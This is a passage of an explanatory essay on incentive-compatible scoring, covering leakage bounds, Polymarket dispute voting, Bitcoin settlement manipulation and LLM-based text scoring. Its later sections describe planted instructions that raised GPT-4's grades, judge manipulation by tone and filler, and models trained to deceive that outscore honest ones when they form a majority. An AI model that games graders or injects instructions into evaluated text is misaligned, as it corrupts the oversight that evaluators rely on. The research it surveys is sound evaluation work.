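If the sources are independent once the signals, reports and decision are fixed, their combined leakage is at most the sum of their separate leakages, because the combined label can't change unless at least one source does. For example, leakages of 0.01 from tests, 0.02 from an audit and 0.04 from a panel add up to 0.07, just under the 0.075 limit. Adding a fourth source with leakage of 0.01 would exceed the limit unless that source also raised the margin.

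Without independence, the sum can be badly wrong. Suppose the company uses two automated graders, each of which passes half of all migrations, and calls in a senior engineer only when they disagree. Independent graders would disagree half the time, but suppose a certain phrase in a report makes these two always disagree, and without it they always agree. The adviser can then decide whether the engineer is called in by including or omitting the phrase. Each grader still passes half of all migrations with or without the phrase, so a company that tests them one at a time will find no leakage.

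Della Penna uses the rule "exactly one of the two", called exclusive-or, to show that a report can fully control the combined label even when it has no influence on either grader's label taken alone. The company can prevent this by giving the graders separate models, sources of randomness and documents. Otherwise it has to test the graders together.

### Proving that leakage is small

Tests can detect leakage more easily than they can rule it out. The company can hold the decision and all other evidence fixed, change the adviser's report, and see whether the labels change. If a program correctly guesses which of two equally likely reports produced a label 55% of the time, the label distributions for the two reports are at least 0.10 apart in total variation distance.

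Finding no difference proves much less. Measuring the difference between two pass rates near 50% to within 0.01 takes about 19,000 labels for each report. Even then, the company has compared only two reports, and leakage depends on the worst report anyone could write.

A guarantee therefore has to come from how the company builds the evaluator. Della Penna takes one from differential privacy, a standard developed for publishing statistics about confidential data. A process is δ-private in the adviser's report if replacing that report with any other multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^δ. The reference is the same process run with a blank placeholder instead of the report. If a result has probability P with the real report, it has probability at least e^(−δ)P with the placeholder, so its probability falls by at most (1 − e^(−δ))P. Since P is at most 1, leakage can't exceed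 1 − e^(−δ).

When δ is small, this bound is nearly equal to δ. If three steps of an evaluation each have a δ of 0.025, the total is 0.075 and leakage is at most 0.072. The δs can be added even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Requiring a finite δ at each step also excludes the two graders, because once the first grader's result is known, the phrase changes the second grader's result from impossible to certain, which no finite δ allows.

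Privacy usually comes from adding random noise. Della Penna leaves the drawbacks of that noise to future work, but they can cancel the benefit. Suppose the company randomly reverses a pass-or-fail verdict 40% of the time. Leakage falls to a fifth of its old value, but so does the margin of an adviser paid for matching the verdict. The margin is no larger relative to leakage than before, and it is now smaller relative to any outside interests.

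Noise is more useful when the report is only one of many influences on the label. Suppose the label is an average of ratings between 0 and 1, and the report could sway only one of the raters. With 500 raters, the standard recipe reaches a δ of 0.075 with a typical error of about 0.03. With 50 raters, the typical error for the same δ is about 0.27, which would hide most differences in quality, so a small company is better off keeping the report away from the evaluator.

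### A reference label for any scheme

All of this presumes that the company has chosen a reference label. Della Penna shows how to construct one for a scheme that never had one:

1. Keep the existing process for producing the label, including everything else it takes in.
2. Remove the adviser's report and insert a "ghost", which is a report drawn at random from a list of possible reports that the company fixed beforehand.
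3. Use the resulting label as the reference.

The adviser's real report can't directly affect this label. Let ε* be the greatest distance between the labels that any two of the adviser's possible reports would produce. The ghost reference has leakage of at most ε*, and any other reference has leakage of at least ε*/2. For example, if two reports lead to labels 0.10 apart, no single reference can be closer than 0.05 to both.

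Della Penna compares this to the revelation principle, a result in economics that lets theorists study any scheme through an equivalent one in which people directly report what they know. Della Penna concludes that every scheme has some measurable leakage, and that a designer gives up no possibilities by separating the label from the report.

When the adviser grades its own work, the theorem is true but useless. The label is whatever grade the adviser writes, so ε* is 1. The ghost reference is a grade from a randomly drawn report, which is unrelated to this migration or to anything the adviser knows about it, so honest reports have no margin over dishonest ones when scored against it. Every reference has leakage of at least 0.5, so the loss 2Lε could be as large as the whole range of the payment. The construction guarantees only that a reference exists, and the company still has to check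 that honest reports do well against it.

Della Penna's paper reports no experiments, but it proposes revealing a report to its evaluator a little at a time and measuring how quickly the truthful margin falls. The paper also does not solve the problems of collusion and false identities. A label built from everyone else's reports gives no protection if the adviser submitted some of those reports under other names.

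### Bettors who vote on their own bets

Prediction markets offer some evidence about influence over labels, because traders with large bets have an obvious reason to seek it. In many markets on Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, anyone who proposes an outcome must post a deposit. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it. If someone does, the question can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA.

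Disputes are rare, and many are mundane. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the challenges studied concerned proposals submitted too early.

The best-known failure began that way, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The market had about $7 million in trading. In March, someone proposed "yes" although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but the vote upheld "yes". Malwa (2025) reported that Polymarket agreed the market had settled too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and gave no refunds.

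CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* reported that one account had built up more than 1.3 million UMA tokens to attack the market, but that nobody appeared to have made much money. The case shows that a vote can settle a question wrongly even when the evidence is public, but it is weaker evidence that people with money on the outcome were responsible.

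The voting rules make such errors hard to correct. Polymarket says that voters can lose some of their tokens for voting incorrectly. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the winning vote defines the correct answer, so a group that controls the vote escapes the penalty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, notes that voters have a reason to follow the expected majority instead of the facts, as in Keynes's contest. They may be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer. When the survey appeared, five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes, and thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass a result.

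Many voters who settle Polymarket disputes also bet on the site. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) reports more than 1,150 disputes in 2026 by May. The Wall Street Journal investigation, as summarized by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had a financial stake in about one dispute in five. Barron's (2026) found a much higher rate in a random sample of 50 votes. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the question, and in every case they voted in line with those bets.

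That pattern doesn't prove dishonesty, since someone who bet on the right answer should also vote for it. UMA's founder told Barron's that the conflicts weren't large enough to matter. Chat logs seen by DL News are more worrying, because in them a token holder says prominent bettors often ask for votes that match their bets. Trading votes this way is the kind of collusion that Della Penna's condition leaves out.

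Liu and colleagues propose tying the voters' risk to the size of each market. The tokens needed to control a vote must be worth at least as much as a group could earn from a false result. If a group could earn $1 million and needs 65% of the votes, voters must put at least $1.54 million at risk on that question. A trusted reviewer can later take tokens from those who backed a false result and use them to compensate the losers. The proposal therefore relies on someone outside the vote who can recognize the right answer, which is easier for a minerals deal than for the quality of an essay.

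### A Bitcoin price that traders could push

A clearer case of bettors influencing a settlement involves no vote. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who owns the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and push the price up.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found strong signs that traders did so. After the launch, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was greatest when the result was nearly even and a small push could decide it. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

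The researchers classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated, without looking at who won. In normal windows, a side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. When a late push went against that side, it lost 34% of the time. If the normal windows show what would have happened without a push, the push changed the label's probability by about 0.33. Some late surges may have been genuine, so the true effect could be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to fall below the 0.075 limit in the earlier example.

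Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, without observing their intent, so the group may include people who were lucky.

In August 2026, after press coverage of an earlier version of the paper, Polymarket changed the label. It now settles the contract on an average price, which since mid-August has covered the last 60 seconds. A push that shifts the price for the final ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as far. The researchers applied their rule to the 79 days before the change and found 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Over an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000.

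Accounts chosen for their past winnings would probably have done worse later anyway, so the fall in profits exaggerates the effect of the change. The trading data are more convincing. The surge in the last ten seconds largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained changed the favourite no more often than in normal windows.

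## Do these scores work when language models write the answers or judge them?

Most of the schemes so far score a probability, a ranking or an answer from a short list, but real advice is mostly text. An adviser may write three pages about a contractor, and the useful part may be one sentence about a backup that nobody tested. Language models can read such reports and help to score them, but they also make fluent, empty reports very easy to produce.

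### Turning text into answers that a rule can score

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, reduce a text to a list of small questions. They worked with university courses in which students review each other's homework and an instructor reviews it too. For each assignment:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
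2. It records each instructor review's verdict on each point, which gives a base rate for every kind of mistake.
3. It records whether a student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's verdicts with the instructor's. Silence counts as reporting the base rate.

Suppose a quarter of submissions have a faulty base case. One suitable rule pays as follows:

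| Student's review | Base case is faulty | Base case is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is faulty | 1 | 0.33 |
| Says it is correct | 0 | 0.67 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A student who hasn't read the homework expects a score of 0.50 whatever they write, while one who reads it and finds out the answer expects 0.75. Wu and Hartline prove that a student who hasn't read the homework can't expect to score higher by writing a review than by saying nothing, even if the language model misreads the review or the student writes it to confuse the model. Whatever the model extracts from such a review is unrelated to this particular submission, so under a proper score it can't be expected to do better than the base rate. For students who did the reading, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the model reads their reviews well enough.

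The researchers tested the method on three courses with 23, 24 and 12 students. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two methods put the students in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The text score in the table is the most consistent of the four versions they tried.

| Comparison | First algorithms course | Second algorithms course | Mechanism design course |
|---|---|---|---|
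| Text score and instructor's grades for the reviews | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's own grades and instructor's grades for the reviews | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Text score and overall course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4's own grades and overall course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's grades for the reviews and overall course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4's grades matched the instructor's more closely in two courses, but the text score was the best guide to how well students did overall. With so few students, some of these differences could be due to chance.

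Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, adjust how much each point counts. For each assignment, they searched for the proper rule whose scores came closest to the instructor's grades. On one assignment, the fitted rule gave a lot of weight to whether the algorithm was correct and little to whether the submission was well structured. Across all assignments, the correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.72, compared with 0.29 when every point counted equally. Part of that gain may be overfitting, because each assignment has only about 23 reviews, the rule has six adjustable numbers for each point, and the paper's main text mentions no test on reviews left out of the fitting.

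### Using one review to predict another

Both methods need an instructor's review as the label. Without one, a company could return to Miller and colleagues' idea of treating Alice's report as a forecast of Bob's, but it would have to know how their reports are related. Nobody can write down that relation for free text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get it from a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text which statements tend to go together. Alice's score is

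ln P(Bob's review | Alice's review)

where P is the probability the model gives to Bob's review after reading Alice's.

Suppose Bob's review mentions a failed backup. The model gives that mention a probability of 0.02 before reading Alice's review. Alice points out that the contractor's backup script has no error handling, which raises the probability to 0.10 and adds ln 5, or about 1.61, to her score.

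But suppose Alice only repeats the contractor's brochure, which promises automatic backups. If this raises the model's probability that Bob will discuss backups from 0.10 to 0.40, she gains 1.39 without offering any insight. A second version of the score therefore has the model read a synopsis first, such as the brochure or a paper's abstract. The probability is then 0.40 with or without Alice's review, so she gains nothing by copying the brochure.

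Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are close enough to the true probabilities. They call this a strong assumption. They had a language model rewrite all the reviews in a uniform style before scoring them, because two reviews can use similar wording without sharing any insight.

They tested both versions on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the older GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The version with the synopsis lowered the scores of model-written reviews more. These are averages over many reviews, so they don't show that the score is precise enough to base the payment for a single review on it. Both models are also old. A current model might notice a real flaw in a paper, and the score should then reward its review.

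### What sways a model judge

The simplest way to score a report is to ask a language model how good it is. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with scores based on mutual information, using peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Every method in the study compared a text with a reference text on the same subject.

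They tried to raise the scores without adding information, for example by rewording the texts, adding the same filler sentences to each one, or making the tone more positive, negative, cautious or emphatic. They also removed or corrupted information to see whether the scores fell.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings, four datasets | Manipulations that raised the score, out of 30 tests | Degradations that failed to lower it, out of 37 tests |
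|---|---|---|---|
| Four model judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| Information score, word by word | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| Information score, whole report | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Information score, claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

The claim-by-claim score applies the subtraction from multi-task peer prediction to text. Suppose Alice and Bob report on the same contractor, and Bob's report, which serves as the reference, makes ten claims. A language model checks how many of them Alice's report supports, then does the same for ten claims from a report on a different contractor. If her report supports six of Bob's claims and two of the unrelated ones, she scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. General praise for the contractor tends to support both sets of claims, so it adds little to her score.

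Rewriting a report without learning anything new can't increase its mutual information with Bob's report. If a score estimates this information to within ε, such rewriting can therefore raise the score by at most 2ε. The leakage bound has the same form. How the researchers used the model mattered more than which model they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher scores in 20 of the 30 manipulation tests when asked to judge, but in none when it only checked claims.

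A score can also pass the manipulation tests by being insensitive. The whole-report score resisted every manipulation but missed 15 of the 37 degradations. The claim-by-claim score did well on both tests, so insensitivity can't be the main explanation for its success. But the manipulations were fixed in advance, so Xu and colleagues recommend further tests in which an adversary searches for new ones, as a model would if it were trained on the score. The judges still agreed with human ratings better than the scores did, so a company that doesn't expect anyone to game the score may reasonably prefer a judge.

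In one degradation, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each text using only limited material, such as a paper's abstract or the opening of a news story. This misled the judges on a set of medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the rewritten answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, and GPT-5-mini scored them 1.01 higher. The judges may have been partly right, because a capable model can answer many medical questions without being shown the evidence.

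Model judges may also favour their own output. In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its scores by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations more than GPT-5-mini did on each of three datasets. This fits a slight preference for writing by a related model, but the two judges differ in many other ways. A more direct cause is that judges often make the same mistakes as the models they grade.

Text can also contain instructions to the judge. In 2024, Wu and Hartline added a paragraph to student reviews, written to look like a system instruction to give a slightly higher grade. GPT-4's grades rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though its prompt included a warning that reviews might contain tricks. Models can also learn such tricks in training, as Kenton and colleagues' solver did.

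### Scoring models against one another

A company may need to evaluate a model that is more capable than any judge it trusts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction for this. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source, another is the target, and a separate model is the expert. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source earns

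ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is its average score as a source. An answer scores positively if it helps the expert predict the others' answers and negatively if it misleads the expert. The expert only has to assign probabilities to text and doesn't have to know the right answer.

The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. They asked for free-form answers, even to questions that were originally multiple choice.

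In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The answers came from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a model judge's grades, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

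The score can also rank models without training them. When Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the same questions, the larger ones tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues also tested resistance to deception by comparing honest and deceptive copies of the same model. The participants had 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Model judges did worse than random guessing at telling the copies apart when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer scores still distinguished the copies when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size.

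Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert can do better because it can't work out the answer alone, so its prediction of the target depends heavily on what the source wrote. An honest source then improves the prediction a lot, and a deceptive one makes it much worse. A strong expert already has a good idea of what the target will say, so the source makes less difference.

The same effect makes the method unreliable when the expert is not much weaker than the participants. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

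| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer score | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correct answers scored slightly worse than wrong ones with the largest expert. The correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no fact. Averaging by subject raises the overall correlation to 0.50, but it varies from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers sensibly suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one, but a company that decides only matters of judgement has no such questions.

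The scores are also relative, so they can show that one model's answers are better than another's but not that either is good enough to rely on. The models are mostly from 2024 and far weaker than current ones, so it is uncertain whether the same pattern holds for today's participants and experts.

The main proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires all the models to share a prior. A second theorem allows different priors but requires many participants and many experts. For example, if a question has four possible answers and the two quantities measuring how much beliefs can vary add up to 2, it takes about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments used only a few of each, so this theorem explains little of their success.

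The theorems also cover only one participant lying at a time, and the results on groups are preliminary. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were.

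### When the models share a mistake

Models can produce the same wrong answer without colluding, for example because they were trained on the same faulty manual. Suppose three models wrongly answer that a migration will preserve a company's dates, and a fourth correctly answers that it won't. The expert starts at even odds and expects any two models to agree 80% of the time. A model then scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for each other model that agrees with it and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for each that doesn't. Each wrong model averages 0.01, and the correct one −0.92. Training the fourth model on these scores would lead it to make the same mistake.

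The deception experiments don't directly test what happens when models share a misconception. Qiu and colleagues checked whether the score only rewarded similarity to an honest majority, and found that the method still worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families. But models instructed to deceive can each invent a different falsehood, whereas models with a shared misconception give the same one.

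This weakness affects any training reward based only on how well models' answers predict or match each other. Xu and colleagues cite *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) as another attempt to train models this way without known answers. A company that uses such a reward needs some questions of the kind it cares about whose answers it can check independently. Otherwise, it can't tell whether its models are becoming more accurate or just more alike.

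### Workers who let a model answer

Shared model answers also cause problems when the company wants human judgement. A crowd worker paid to label offensive comments can paste the comments into a chatbot and submit its answers. If several workers do this, their labels agree, and ordinary peer scoring rewards them. Like the contractor's polished website, the chatbot's answer is a cue that takes little effort to get.

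Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, neutralize such a cue. The company first has a language model label the comments, then calculates the multi-task score separately for each group of comments that the model gave the same label.

Among the comments that the company's model calls offensive, a worker who copies the model's labels calls every comment offensive. The copier therefore agrees with any colleague equally often on the same comment and on different ones, and scores zero. If people would find 70% of these comments offensive, and two careful workers each judge them correctly 90% of the time, the two agree on 82% of shared comments and 55% of unrelated ones. Their score is the difference, 0.27.

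The researchers tested the method on two sets of human labels. In one, workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, workers chose the better of two model-written answers in 10,461 comparisons. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers calculated the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

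This probability averaged 0.85 on the comparisons of model-written answers, compared with 0.70 for the best of the other methods. It was 0.77 compared with 0.45 at the bottom tenth of the results, where the mix of cheaters was unfavourable. The average gain on the social media labels was only 0.01 or 0.02. Some of the real workers may also have been cheating, so no method could have reached a perfect score.

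The main practical difficulty is that the company doesn't know which chatbot the workers use. After the researchers accounted for one model's labels, another model's labels often remained considerably correlated with people's. Even two sets of labels from the same model stayed correlated after the researchers accounted for a third set. The method can therefore catch workers who copy or guess, but it can't reliably catch those who do the work and then combine their own answers with a chatbot's. Before this adjustment, GPT-4's labels on the comparison task agreed with an expert's more than two experts agreed with each other. A company that only wants accurate labels may not mind the copying, but a company that wants to know what people think should.

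### Sources competing for a place in a summary

AI search tools merge several web pages into one answer, which gives website owners a reason to influence the model that writes it. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score the pages against one another and reward the good ones with a place in the summary instead of money:

1. A language model summarizes the other pages and splits the summary into separate claims. The page being scored has no influence on this list.
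2. It records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. Each page receives a multi-task score, with claims in place of contractors.
4. Pages below a threshold drop out, and the model writes the final summary from the rest.

To save computing, the researchers split the pages into two random groups and score each group on claims drawn from the other.

The researchers tested this on two collections of questions with known answers. For each question, they generated four reliable pages, a correct page with little detail, a page with a plausible falsehood, and a page with instructions to the summarizing model. A language model then judged whether each summary gave the right answer.

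| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Only claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Pages selected by peer score | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The first row shows how easily a few bad pages can mislead a small model, even though five of the seven pages had the right answer. The improvement is large, but the test was favourable because the four reliable pages were paraphrases of the same reference answer, so they agreed with each other more than independent websites would.

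Jiang and colleagues also added four pages that contradicted every claim, which scored close to zero because they contradicted unrelated claims just as consistently. A group that lies selectively is harder to stop. Suppose half of the claims are true, and honest pages support 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, while dishonest pages do the reverse. The scoring formula then gives each page 0.32 when it is compared with a page of the same kind and −0.32 when it is compared with a page of the other kind.

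With five honest pages and two dishonest ones, the honest pages score 0.11 on average, above the researchers' threshold of 0.06, and the dishonest ones score −0.21. With four honest pages and three dishonest ones, the honest pages average zero and the dishonest ones −0.11. Every page then falls below the threshold, so there are no pages left to summarize.
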